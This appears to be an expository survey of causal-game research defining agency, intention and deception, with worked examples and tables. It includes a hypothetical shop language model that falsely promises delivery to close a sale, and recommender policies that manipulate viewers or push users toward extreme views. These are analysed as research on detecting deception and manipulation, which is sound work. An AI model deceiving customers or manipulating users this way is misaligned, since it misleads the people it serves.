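# Agency, intention and deception defined in structural causal games

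## Causal models and games as descriptions of decision-makers

A structural causal game is a mathematical model of a situation where one or more agents make decisions. It contains variables, equations that compute most of them from their causes, and labels that mark some variables as decisions and others as payoffs, each belonging to a named agent. Over roughly the last five years, a group of researchers, most of them at Oxford, Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, has used these models to state exact conditions under which a system is an agent, intends an outcome or deceives somebody. These conditions refer to what a system does and what it would do if circumstances changed, so one can test software against them without first deciding whether software has a mind.

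In a hypothetical case, a shop uses a language model to answer customers, and the manager has instructed it to close as many sales as possible. A customer asks whether a heater will arrive before Friday. The model receives the stock record as input, which shows that it will not, but replies that it will, and the customer pays. The conditions have to settle who deceived the customer. It may have been the language model, the manager, who never saw the message, or a single agent made up of the two. Training adds another candidate, because, as Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents*, a finished system and the same system taken together with the process that created it can differ in whether they count as agents. Each of these answers corresponds to a different causal graph of the same events.

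### Variables, settings and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by an equation from its causes and from random inputs. A small example comes from Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, who describe a video recommender and one viewer. It needs three variables: the viewer's preference X, the content shown D, and whether the viewer watches, H. Suppose for the moment that a fixed program shows every viewer what he or she likes. The equations are then:

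- X = e, where the random input e is "comedy" or "drama" with probability 1/2 each
- D = X
- H = "watch" if D = X or if D is addictive content, and "not watch" otherwise

A setting is an assignment of values to all the random inputs. There are two settings here, e = comedy and e = drama. Once the setting is fixed, the equations determine everything else, so the only uncertainty in the model is about which setting obtains. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form, in which each variable has its own random input, the inputs are independent of one another, and no variable causes itself through any chain of equations.

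An intervention replaces a variable's equation with another one. For example, the intervention do(D = comedy) shows comedy to everybody. It removes the equation D = X and the arrow from X to D, but leaves the equations for X and H unchanged. Half of the viewers then watch. By contrast, if we only observe that D is comedy, we can be certain that the viewer watches, because in the original model comedy goes only to those who like it. The new equation need not set the variable to a constant. Ward and colleagues consider a viewer immune to addictive content, for whom H is "watch" only when D = X.

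Settings also let us work out what a particular viewer would have done if the program had shown something else. In the setting e = drama, the program shows drama and the viewer watches. If we keep this setting, replace the equation for D with D = comedy, and recompute, we find that the same viewer would not have watched. A model containing only probabilities could not in general answer such a question, because it would not specify which features of the actual case to keep in the imagined one.

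### Adding a decision and a payoff

Deleting the equation for D turns the program into a decision-maker. D becomes a decision, and an agent supplies the missing rule. Adding a payoff variable U, equal to 1 if the viewer watches and 0 if not, then gives a structural causal influence model, whose graph is a causal influence diagram. Everitt and colleagues credit the statistician Philip Dawid with the original 2002 proposal.

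Arrows into a decision have a special meaning. They are information links, and they show what the agent can observe when it decides. The arrow from X to D, which used to represent an equation, now represents the fact that the recommender has worked out the viewer's preference from past behaviour. A policy is a rule that turns these observations into a decision. If the agent randomises, the policy also uses a private random input. Once someone has written in a policy π, the model is an ordinary structural causal model again, and one can compute the expected utility, which is the payoff in each setting weighted by the probability of that setting:

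E_π[U] = Σ_e P(e) · U_π(e)

With two possible observations and three kinds of content, there are nine deterministic policies. Ward and colleagues single out two as optimal, a "helpful" one that matches the viewer's preference and a "manipulative" one that always shows addictive content. Both earn 1, as do the two policies that match one group of viewers and show addictive content to the other. The payoff gives the recommender no reason to prefer helping to manipulating. If the information link is removed, the viewer and the payoff stay the same, but the recommender can no longer observe the viewer's preference and must show everyone the same thing. Always showing addictive content is then the only optimal policy, since it still earns 1 while showing everyone comedy or everyone drama earns 1/2.

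### Several agents

A structural causal game extends this to any number of agents, each with its own decisions and payoffs. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account, which combines two older frameworks. Judea Pearl's causal models supplied the equations, interventions and counterfactuals, but did not represent agents who pursue goals. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams (2003) represented the decisions and payoffs of several agents, but the arrows between the other variables did not have to stand for causes. Hammond and colleagues require the game to be a correct causal model whatever policies the agents adopt, so these arrows must stand for causes.

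The definition requires the modeller to label beforehand which variables are decisions and which agent makes each one. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume these labels without much justification. In the shop example, one modeller might draw two agents, a manager who decides on the instruction and a language model that decides on the message. Another might give both decisions to a single agent, the company, with a single payoff. A third might treat the message as an ordinary variable, with a fixed equation that computes it from the instruction and the stock record, and leave the manager as the only decision-maker on the seller's side. All three are well-formed games. Below, a frame means a choice of variables and their possible values.

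When there are several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. An agent's policy is a best response if no other policy would give the agent a higher expected utility, holding all other agents' policies fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a list of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a signalling game that goes back to the economist Michael Spence. A worker, equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer a job, with information about the worker's education but not their temperament. The job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university reduces a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 if it turns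 a hard worker away.

If a share s of the applicants with a given education are hard-working, the firm's average payoff is 3s − 2(1 − s) from hiring them and −s from rejecting them, so hiring is better whenever s is above 1/3. The worker weighs the cost of university against the difference it makes to the chance of a job. The table lists the game's three kinds of equilibrium and what happens in each if someone then sends every worker to university without the firm's knowledge.

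| Equilibrium | Worker's expected payoff | Worker's payoff under secret compulsory university |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies. The firm hires everyone without a degree, and would hire a graduate with some probability q, which can be anything from 0 to 1. | 5 | 5q − 3/2, so anything from −3/2 to 7/2 |
| Lazy workers do not study and half of the hard workers do. The firm hires all graduates, and the others with probability 4/5. | 4 | 7/2 |
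| Everybody studies. The firm hires all graduates, and would hire someone without a degree with a probability of at most 3/5. | 7/2 | 7/2 |

In the first row, where nobody studies, the firm never meets a graduate, so its rule for graduates doesn't affect its payoff and can be arbitrarily harsh. The secret intervention makes the firm apply that rule. Hammond and colleagues give only the two end values, −3/2 and 7/2, but every value between them is also possible. A question about a game may therefore have a range of answers, so one has to check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium or only in some.

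### Interventions the agents know of, and interventions they do not

Now suppose the firm learns that university is compulsory before it fixes its hiring rule. All applicants are graduates and half of them are hard-working, which is above the threshold of 1/3, so the firm hires them all. The worker's expected payoff is 5 − 3/2 = 7/2, a single value instead of a range. Hammond and colleagues work through a related case in which a public lottery sends half of all workers to university. A degree then carries no information about temperament, the firm does best to hire everybody, and the worker's expected payoff is 17/4.

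Hammond and colleagues call an intervention *pre-policy* if the agents know of it when they choose their policies and *post-policy* if they do not. They state explicitly that the distinction depends on what the agents know rather than on timing, so a change made in secret a year before the game began is still post-policy. To calculate the effect of a pre-policy intervention, one alters the game and then solves it, whereas for a post-policy intervention one solves the original game and then alters the result.

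The distinction also matters with a single agent. Suppose the viewer becomes immune to the addictive content that the recommender always shows. If the recommender's policy stays the same, its expected utility falls from 1 to 0. If it can choose again in light of the change, it matches the viewer's preference and its expected utility stays at 1. For a system that learns by trial and error, "knowing" of a change need not involve anything like awareness. Kenton and colleagues suggest treating an intervention as pre-policy if it holds in every episode from which the system learns, and as post-policy if it occurs in a single episode after learning has settled down. Retraining the recommender on immune viewers is therefore a pre-policy intervention, while putting the trained recommender in front of one such viewer is a post-policy intervention. Their definition of an agent, roughly a system that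 would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently, relies on pre-policy interventions. They represent these as changes to a *mechanism variable*, which stands for how another variable depends on its causes.

In a more realistic example, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed to ban home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones, and expected customers to be better off on average. Insurers would know of the ban before setting their prices, so Hammond and colleagues treat it as a pre-policy intervention in a game with two insurers and one customer, using figures from the British market. Before the ban, renewing customers pay £244. After it, one insurer charges everybody £288 and the other £250, because enough customers never switch, and the customer's average gain falls from £52 to about £23. The model covers only two firms and a single year,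 so it is weak evidence about insurance, but it shows that the sign of an effect can depend on whether the agents adapt.

With both kinds of intervention, either every agent knows about the change or none does. Neither fits the shop well, because the manager can change the software's instructions without telling the customer. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) removes this restriction by letting each agent choose its policy in response to whichever interventions are visible to it. The paper also proves that any causal intervention can be broken down into four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism variable, adding a variable and removing a variable.

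### A model of the world or of an agent's picture of it

A graph with equations can describe the world as it is or as an agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues call these the objective and subjective interpretations, and illustrate the difference with a case philosophers have long discussed. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The pedestrian and the uncle are two people in Louis's subjective model, where the crash affects only the pedestrian, but they are one person in the objective model, where the crash kills the uncle.

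The subjective reading is the usual one for questions about intention, since what people intend depends on what they believe. The objective reading is more useful to an observer who can see only the system's behaviour. The two readings may differ in the shop example. If the manager believes that the software always repeats the stock record faithfully, then in the manager's model the instruction to close sales has no effect on whether the message is true, although in the world it does. It is unclear how one would find out which causal model, if any, to attribute to the language model.

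In using Nash equilibrium, Hammond and colleagues also assume that all agents know the game's equations and probabilities, and are ignorant only of the variables they cannot observe. They note that this assumption could be relaxed, but leave aside the complications that would follow. The assumption is strong when messages can be false. If the software promised delivery by Friday whatever the stock record showed, a customer who knew this policy would learn nothing from the promise and would decide as if they had not received it. To represent a customer who trusts the promise, the modeller must either have the software tell the truth often enough to be worth believing, or give the customer a different model from the one that describes the shop.

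## Finding agents by testing what a system adapts to

Kenton and colleagues want to find out by experiment, rather than assume, which variables in a game are decisions and who makes them. Their test is whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails. It reduces the flow of water as well as a purpose-made plug would, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

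The definition does not refer to consciousness, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases a purely "functional" notion of agency on it. An observer can apply the definition without knowing in advance who is deciding or what they want. However, the observer needs to know what the system would do in circumstances that have not arisen, which requires either experiments or knowledge of how the system works.

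### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' smallest example is a row of three squares with a mouse in the middle. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) is the chosen side with probability 0.75 and the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and the payoff (U) is 1 if the mouse finds it and 0 if not. The mouse chooses without seeing the cheese.

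A mouse that chooses right finds the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30. Suppose the experimenter now moves the cheese, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1. Choosing right then succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, and a mouse that has had time to learn this switches to the left. More treacherous ice has the same effect. If the cheese stays mostly on the right but the mouse lands where it chose only a quarter of the time, choosing right again succeeds with probability 0.30. In general, if the mouse lands where it chose with probability p and the cheese is on the right with probability q, choosing right succeeds with probability

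pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2 + (2p − 1)(2q − 1)/2

so right is the better choice when p and q are both above 1/2 or both below it.

Mechanism variables represent p, q and the mouse's way of choosing, which the causal graph D → X → U leaves out. Each ordinary variable has its own mechanism variable. The mechanism of X (M_X) contains p, the mechanism of U (M_U) contains q, and the mechanism of D (M_D) is the mouse's decision rule. Changing M_X or M_U is a pre-policy intervention, and the mouse can adapt to it. Changing an ordinary variable is a post-policy intervention. For example, if the experimenter picks up the mouse in a single trial and puts it on the left, X changes but the decision rule does not.

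Because the mouse responds to the position of the cheese, there is an arrow from M_U to M_D. The arrow is shorthand for earlier rounds of learning, so it can exist even though the mouse chooses before it finds or misses the cheese. Kenton and colleagues explain such arrows with a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The reward in round one depends on the reward mechanism, and the program's rule in round two depends on that reward. When the two rounds are merged into a single graph and the events of round one are left out, an arrow from the reward mechanism to the decision rule remains.

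Much of machine learning that uses causal models assumes there are no arrows of this kind, so changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. This assumption is reasonable for physical laws. For example, the relation between altitude and air temperature is the same however mountainous a country is. But the assumption fails wherever an agent is present, and the procedure for finding agents is to look for these failures.

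### Discovering the edges

The procedure starts with a list of variables and their mechanism variables. For every ordered pair, the experimenter holds all the other variables fixed, changes the first of the pair, and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. If it does for any setting of the others, an arrow goes into the graph. The mouse example has six variables and so thirty ordered pairs, of which seven turn out to have an arrow:

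- D → X and X → U
- one arrow from each mechanism variable to the variable it governs
- M_X → M_D and M_U → M_D

Holding everything else fixed separates direct influence from influence that passes through a third variable. It also means the experimenter must try many settings, because some of them hide a direct influence. If the ice is so slippery that the mouse lands on either side with probability 1/2 whatever it chooses, moving the cheese would not change its behaviour. The experimenter can detect the arrow from M_U to M_D only on ice where the mouse's choice affects where it lands.

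Measuring a decision rule requires watching the system over many trials after its learning has settled down, and strictly speaking over infinitely many. If the system learns by trial and error, each change to a mechanism therefore requires a new round of training. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods could replace testing all pairs, but these usually require further assumptions.

So far, the graph does not distinguish what the mouse wants from what it merely uses. The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, although the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese. The experimenter can separate the two by cutting a variable off from its effects. This means changing the mechanism of every variable it directly affects, so that those variables no longer depend on their causes, and letting the mouse learn of the change.

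To cut the mouse's position off from its effects, the experimenter hands out cheese with probability 1/2 wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so it stops. The payoff U has no effects within the model to cut, so the mouse keeps responding to the position of the cheese. It would stop only if its choice had no effect, for example if the experimenter put it on a random side regardless of what it chose.

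An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is a *terminal edge* if V's mechanism still responds to changes in W's mechanism when W is cut off from its effects, but stops responding when V is cut off from its own effects. The first condition indicates that the system values W for its own sake, and the second indicates that V was adapting for the sake of something downstream. In the mouse example, M_U → M_D is terminal and M_X → M_D is not.

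### From edges to agents and back

The terminal edges determine each variable's type. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge points to its mechanism, and a payoff if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. All other variables are ordinary. Decisions and payoffs connected by a chain of terminal edges belong to the same agent. Deleting the mechanism variables then leaves a game graph in which arrows into decisions are information links. In the mouse example, this procedure identifies one agent with decision D and payoff U. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, but no mechanism responds to any other, there are no terminal edges and therefore no agents.

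In the shop example from the introduction, engineers might retrain the language model in a simulated shop where customers cancel any order that arrives late, so that a false promise no longer leads to a sale. If the retrained model stops making false promises, that is evidence that its message is a decision. If it continues, the test is inconclusive, because the model might still adapt to some other change. Testing the finished model without retraining could give a different answer. Kenton and colleagues hold that a policy learned by trial and error is not in general an agent once training is over, since it can no longer adapt, but that the policy together with its training process is an agent.

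The conversion also works in the other direction, from a game to a graph with mechanism variables. For each decision, this requires finding the mechanisms the agent would need to know to choose well. Koller and Milch had already found a graphical test for this. The test adds an imaginary extra cause to a variable and checks whether that cause could still provide information about the agent's later payoffs, given the decision and everything the agent observed when making it. If so, an arrow runs from that variable's mechanism to the decision rule. The arrow is terminal if the variable is one of the agent's payoffs and the decision affects it by a route that does not pass through another of the agent's payoffs. For the mouse, this recovers M_X → M_D and M_U → M_D, and only the latter is terminal.

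Under the assumptions in the next section, Kenton and colleagues prove that translating a game into a mechanism graph and back returns the original game. Translating a mechanism graph into a game and back can lose information, because a game graph cannot show the mechanism of a non-decision variable responding to another mechanism. Any arrow for such a response disappears.

### The conditions for a correct result

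The main theorem is that if a system is a causal game satisfying five assumptions, the procedure recovers its exact game graph, even though nobody knows the game beforehand. This includes the causal arrows, the decisions, the payoffs and the division into agents.

| Assumption | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Link each decision to the payoffs of the same agent that it affects without passing through another of that agent's payoffs. The connected groups that result are exactly the agents, and each has at least one decision and one payoff. | Every decision has a payoff through which one can detect it, and counting groups gives the number of agents. |
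| Whatever changes the experimenter makes to the mechanisms, every agent plays a best response in every situation it might face. | A change that matters to an agent shows up in its behaviour, and arrows into decisions represent information that it uses. |
| Each agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good decision rules. | Agents never switch for no reason, so a switch always means that the consequences have changed. |
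| Terminal edges point only to the mechanisms of decisions. | Nothing else can pass for a decision. |
| The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. | For every decision there is some experiment that reveals it. |

The proof considers a decision with two options, 0 and 1, and a payoff that the decision affects. The experimenter makes every variable on the route between them copy the one before, so that the payoff equals the decision. An agent that plays a best response then chooses 1. If the experimenter reverses the last step, the agent chooses 0, so its decision rule responds to the payoff's mechanism. It would still respond if the payoff were cut off from its own effects. If the experimenter instead cuts the decision off from its effects, all options become equally good, and the agent's rule stays the same because its order of preference is fixed.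 The edge from payoff to decision rule is therefore terminal.

The fixed order of preference matters because the video recommender of the previous section had four optimal policies, some helpful and some manipulative. Without a rule for breaking ties, it might switch between them when the experimenter changed something irrelevant, and a false arrow would appear in the graph.

Two of the assumptions limit what the theorem can establish. The first is that agents follow an optimal policy. Trained systems often learn a policy that is good but not optimal, so their behaviour may not change when the best policy does. The second, more fundamental assumption is that only decisions receive terminal edges, which rules out in advance any non-agent that would pass the test. The theorem therefore proves that the procedure recovers the agents in a model that already contains them, which checks the method's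 consistency. Whether everything that passes the test deserves to be called an agent depends on the definition itself.

Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the procedure finds a given decision, though it may mislabel other things as decisions. The model must include a payoff that the decision affects, or at least a variable between the two, and this payoff or variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make a change that alters the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. These conditions are closer to what a laboratory experiment could meet, but the paper's own examples are theoretical and use models whose equations or structure are known.

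### A recommender that optimises a model of its user

The procedure was useful for re-examining an earlier safety analysis in *Agent Incentives*, which shares one author, Tom Everitt, with *Discovering Agents*. Content recommenders may push people towards extreme views, because it is easier to predict what people with extreme views will click on. Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks, calculated from a model of the user's initial opinion, instead of actual clicks. In their graph, the content affects both the predicted clicks and the user's later opinion, but no arrow leads from the later opinion to the predicted clicks. They concluded that the recommender had no incentive to change the user's opinion, and considered the design safe.

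Whether it is safe depends on where the prediction comes from. Suppose the engineers fit the model to records of past users. Those who saw extreme content adopted more extreme opinions and then clicked on 80 per cent of what they were shown, while those who saw mild content clicked on 60 per cent. The model learns to score extreme content higher, and the recommender learns to show it. If extreme content had put people off, so that they clicked on only 40 per cent, the model would have scored mild content higher and the recommender would have learned to show that instead. The recommender's policy therefore depends on how content changes people's opinions, although the recommender never receives a payoff for an actual click.

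These numbers are invented, but Kenton and colleagues describe the same structure. With mechanism variables in the graph, an arrow runs from the mechanism of the user's later opinion to the mechanism of predicted clicks, and a terminal edge runs from there to the recommender's decision rule. They read this chain as a sign that the recommender influences its users in a goal-directed way. That goes a little beyond their definition, because if one holds the prediction formula fixed, the recommender no longer responds to the way opinions change. The later opinion therefore does not count as a payoff, and the game graph looks just as Everitt and colleagues drew it. Whether or not this influence counts as goal-directed, engineers who train the model on users whom extreme content makes more predictable may get a recommender that makes its users more extreme.

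Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a prediction that does not depend on how users react to what they see. In that case, there is no arrow between the two mechanisms, and their conclusion stands. The same game graph thus describes both a safe system and an unsafe one. Kenton and colleagues infer that an incentive analysis based on the game graph alone is reliable only if the mechanisms of all non-decision variables are independent of other mechanisms. They consider this assumption reasonable in many cases, but it is a poor one when a payoff comes from a model trained on human behaviour.

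### Two agents that come out as one

The procedure gives wrong answers when agents share a payoff. In one example, an assistance game, a human and a robot take turns making two decisions each, and both receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, but the robot has to infer them from the human's actions. All four decisions respond to the mechanism of the shared payoff. Terminal edges connect them all, so the procedure identifies a single agent with four decisions.

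Kenton and colleagues think the arrows are correct but the grouping is wrong. They suggest looking at memory, because an agent that makes several decisions and remembers what it knew before can normally work out its decision rules one after another. In the assistance game, however, the best way for the human to signal a preference depends on how the robot interprets signals, and the best interpretation depends on how the human signals. This circular dependence could mark the boundary between two agents, but Kenton and colleagues leave the idea for later work.

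The same thing would happen in the shop if the manager and the language model both adapted to whatever closes sales. The procedure would merge them into one agent, and we could no longer ask which of them deceived the customer. This merger is less obviously wrong, since people do speak of a company as wanting something. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a test for when such talk is justified. Roughly, a group is a collective agent if a simpler model that replaces the group with one agent makes the same predictions as the detailed model under every intervention that one can translate from the detailed model to the simple one.

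A shared payoff does not guarantee this. In one example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. They could be a manager and a sales assistant who each choose a cautious (0) or forceful (1) style. If both are cautious, neither gains by changing alone, so they can keep receiving 1 indefinitely. A single agent making both choices would always receive 2. The two-agent model has two equilibria and the one-agent model has only one, so the pair is not a collective agent.

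Whether two decision-makers count as one agent or two depends on the kind of rationality one assumes. Jørgensen and colleagues define a "first mover" as an agent that chooses assuming the others will adapt to its choice. Two first movers with accurate beliefs about each other would both choose 1 and so behave exactly like one agent. On this account, the human and the robot in an assistance game form one agent or two depending on whether they can get stuck in a poor arrangement that neither can improve alone. Kenton and colleagues' grouping rule does not include this condition.

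Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how closely a group behaves like a single agent. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country may pollute. The interventions, which might represent taxes or advocacy, make pollution less attractive to individual citizens. A neural network learns to translate these changes into changes in the preferences of whole countries. The researchers then test how well a model that treats each country as one agent predicts the resulting pollution, compared with a baseline that always predicts the pollution level that occurs without intervention.

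| How each country decides | Error of the model with national agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Payments make it worthwhile for citizens to state their true preferences, and the country maximises the total | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A citizen chosen at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The success in the first row was certain in advance, because the citizens' total payoff has the same mathematical form as the payoff the model assigns to a country. The median voting result is more informative, because a country was not guaranteed to behave like a single agent under that rule. The model's error there is still 89 per cent below the baseline. When a random citizen decides, treating countries as agents gives worse predictions than assuming no change. The simulation is deliberately simple and provides little evidence about real countries, but it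 shows how collective agency can be a matter of degree.

If no member of a group has a decision rule that responds to changes elsewhere, then under certain conditions the group as a whole is not an adaptive agent either. One condition is that the simpler model must not merge different values of anything the group might respond to.

### An agent that the procedure overlooks

The procedure can also fail to find an agent. In an example with two agents, the first agent's decision affects only the second agent's payoff, and the first agent's own payoff depends on what the second agent does. A museum that searches bags might be such a case. The searches matter to visitors because they would rather not be caught with a banned item. If the museum cares only about whether visitors bring such items in, then once the visitors' policy is fixed, it does equally well whether it searches or not, because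 a search does not change what a visitor has already packed. The museum therefore has no reason to respond to anything.

No terminal edge then reaches the museum's decision rule, and the procedure classifies the museum's decision and payoff as ordinary variables. In reality, the museum may well search bags because a reputation for searching deters people. Its decision *rule* influences the visitors' rule, which influences what they bring. The assumption that every agent plays a best response to the others' fixed policies excludes this kind of reasoning. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to influence their payoffs through their decision rules and how to extend the procedure to find them. The first movers described by Jørgensen and colleagues are agents of this type, since they consider how others will respond to their policy.

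The gap matters for AI systems that interact repeatedly. A system may benefit from making threats or keeping promises only because others come to expect this of it. An experimenter who holds everyone else's policy fixed would miss this reason for its behaviour.

### Judging agency from behaviour alone

An older proposal needs no interventions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that one can explain a system either mechanically or by attributing goals to it. They call a system a device if the best description of it is a table of responses to inputs, and an agent if the best description is a goal that it pursues, perhaps with occasional errors. Starting from even odds, an observer computes how probable the observed behaviour would be under each type of description, and then applies Bayes' rule:

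P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each type of description covers many possible systems, and the most general version of the theory gives more weight to systems with shorter descriptions. This is why Kenton and colleagues summarise the proposal as defining agents by compressibility. A falling stone is a device, because saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola. By contrast, a mechanical description of the neural network that proposes moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo would list an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, while saying that the network is trying to win at Go takes only a few words.

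Kenton and colleagues object that this cannot work in very simple cases, where a behaviour is already so short to describe that mentioning a goal saves nothing. The mouse illustrates this under the formulas that Orseau and colleagues use in their experiments. In these formulas, a device has an unknown tendency to choose each option in each situation, and an agent has an unknown rate of error in pursuing its goal, with all values equally likely beforehand. Suppose the mouse always faces the same situation and has two options, one of which is best for any goal it might have. If it chooses that option k times in n trials, both types of description give its behaviour the same probability, k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at exactly 1/2, however many trials one observes.

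The probability that the mouse is an agent rises if the situation varies. Suppose the mouse can see the cheese before it chooses, the cheese is on each side in five of ten trials, and the mouse always chooses the side with the cheese. A device has a separate tendency for each side, so it would behave this way with probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. An agent whose goal is either to reach or to avoid the cheese has only a single error rate, so it would behave this way with probability 1/11. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the mouse is an agent is then 36/47, or about 0.77. Passive observation can therefore provide some of the evidence that Kenton and colleagues get from interventions, if circumstances happen to vary in the right way.

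Their other objection is that a method that considers only what a system does might mistake a system that is optimal by accident, such as the rock in the pipe, for an agent. The rock is not a very convincing example, since a rock that always does the same thing is also extremely easy to describe as a device. AlphaGo's network is a better test. Once trained, it would go on playing by the old rules if somebody changed how the game is won. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, it is therefore an agent only in combination with the process that trained it. For Orseau and colleagues, it is well described in terms of goals, even though it only reacts to the current board. There is good reason to use their description to predict the network's next move, but finding out whether it would still pursue victory under new rules requires an experiment that changes the rules.

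Definitions based on behaviour also have to deal with trivial goals. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that everything is an agent relative to a payoff that never changes, because every action is then optimal. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This condition excludes the rock, but it is weaker than the test with terminal edges. In the recommender example, the formula for predicted clicks changes when users react differently to content, so it would count as a non-trivial agent relative to a constant payoff. It fails the test of Kenton and colleagues because the model contains nothing downstream of the formula that it could be adapting to influence.

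Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, they argue that whether a system adapts at all depends on what one counts as a change. One can say that a policy adapts whenever its output varies with its input, or that it never adapts because it is a fixed function from inputs to outputs. Distinguishing decisions from decision rules answers part of this objection. A mouse that turns towards cheese it can see is applying its rule, and it adapts only if it changes that rule.

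But this assumes that the model includes what the mouse can see. If the modeller leaves it out, the decision rule is just how often the mouse goes left or right. A mouse that always heads for visible cheese then appears to adapt whenever the cheese moves. Cutting off the effects of its choice would expose the error here, because the mouse would keep turning towards the cheese even when turning no longer made any difference.

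## Defining the outcomes an agent intends

A decision usually has many effects, and an agent makes it for the sake of only some of them. To identify those, Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

In the paper's first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance money is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage and risking arrest are together worth −4, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is worth 6 and leaving it alone 0. If Bob would receive the money whatever he did, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10. He would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to collect the insurance. If instead Alice would lose her car whatever he did, leaving the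 garage alone would still be worth 0, and he would still light the fire. He therefore did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would destroy it.

### Several reasons and several settings

The simple test can fail when an agent has more than one reason to act. Suppose Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends, and to get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 6 to her and the donation costs 10, so donating is worth 8. If she were sure of one benefit anyway, keeping the money would be worth only 6, so she would still donate, and by the simple test, she intended none of the three. If she were sure of two, keeping the money would be worth 12, so she would keep it.

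Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that passes the test and no smaller subset of that set passes. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to a pair that meets this condition. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which she does not care about. Any set that passes with the newsletter also passes without it, so she did not intend to receive it.

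The test needs another refinement to handle chance. A spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, but some signals never arrive. A submarine that receives no signal picks a direction at random. If it picks the minefield, the spy wanted this outcome but did not cause it. The test must therefore be able to guarantee an outcome in some settings and leave it unchanged in others.

### The formal definition

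Suppose an agent follows policy π, and we want to know whether it intentionally causes the values that a group of variables O takes in setting e. We also need a reference set, which contains the alternative policies we compare with π. Ward and colleagues require three things:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O. Each variable V in Y has its own set of settings W_V, and e belongs to W_V for every V in O.
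2. The reference set contains an alternative policy π′ for which E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U_fix]. Here U_fix is the payoff if each V in Y takes, in the settings W_V, the value it would have had under π.
3. The inequality fails if one removes any variables from Y or any settings from the sets W_V.

The left side of the inequality is what the agent expects from its actual policy, π. On the right side, the agent follows the alternative, π′, but the chosen variables behave in the chosen settings as if it had followed π. In all other settings, those variables follow their usual equations. If the inequality holds, π was preferable to π′ because of the values it gave the chosen variables in the chosen settings.

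For Bob, there is one setting, Y contains only the insurance payment, and the inequality is 6 ≤ 10. With nothing fixed, it would be 6 ≤ 0, which is false, so Y must include the payment. Adding the car to Y leaves the inequality true but violates the third condition. The definition covers a single decision, although choosing a whole policy for a longer task can count as one.

### The recommender and its alternatives

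The video recommender earns 1 whenever the viewer watches, and the viewer always watches addictive content. Ward and colleagues conclude that a recommender that shows only addictive content intends the viewer to watch, because any other policy would do just as well if the viewer were certain to watch anyway. This reasoning addresses the second condition, but under the third, whether the recommender intends the viewer to watch depends on the alternative policy.

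| Alternative policy | What it earns | Viewers who must be certain to watch before it earns 1 | Viewers whom the recommender intends to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everyone the genre they dislike | 0 | All | All |
| Show everyone comedy | 1/2 | Those who like drama | Those who like drama |
| Show everyone drama | 1/2 | Those who like comedy | Those who like comedy |
| Show everyone the genre they like (the helpful policy) | 1 | None | None |

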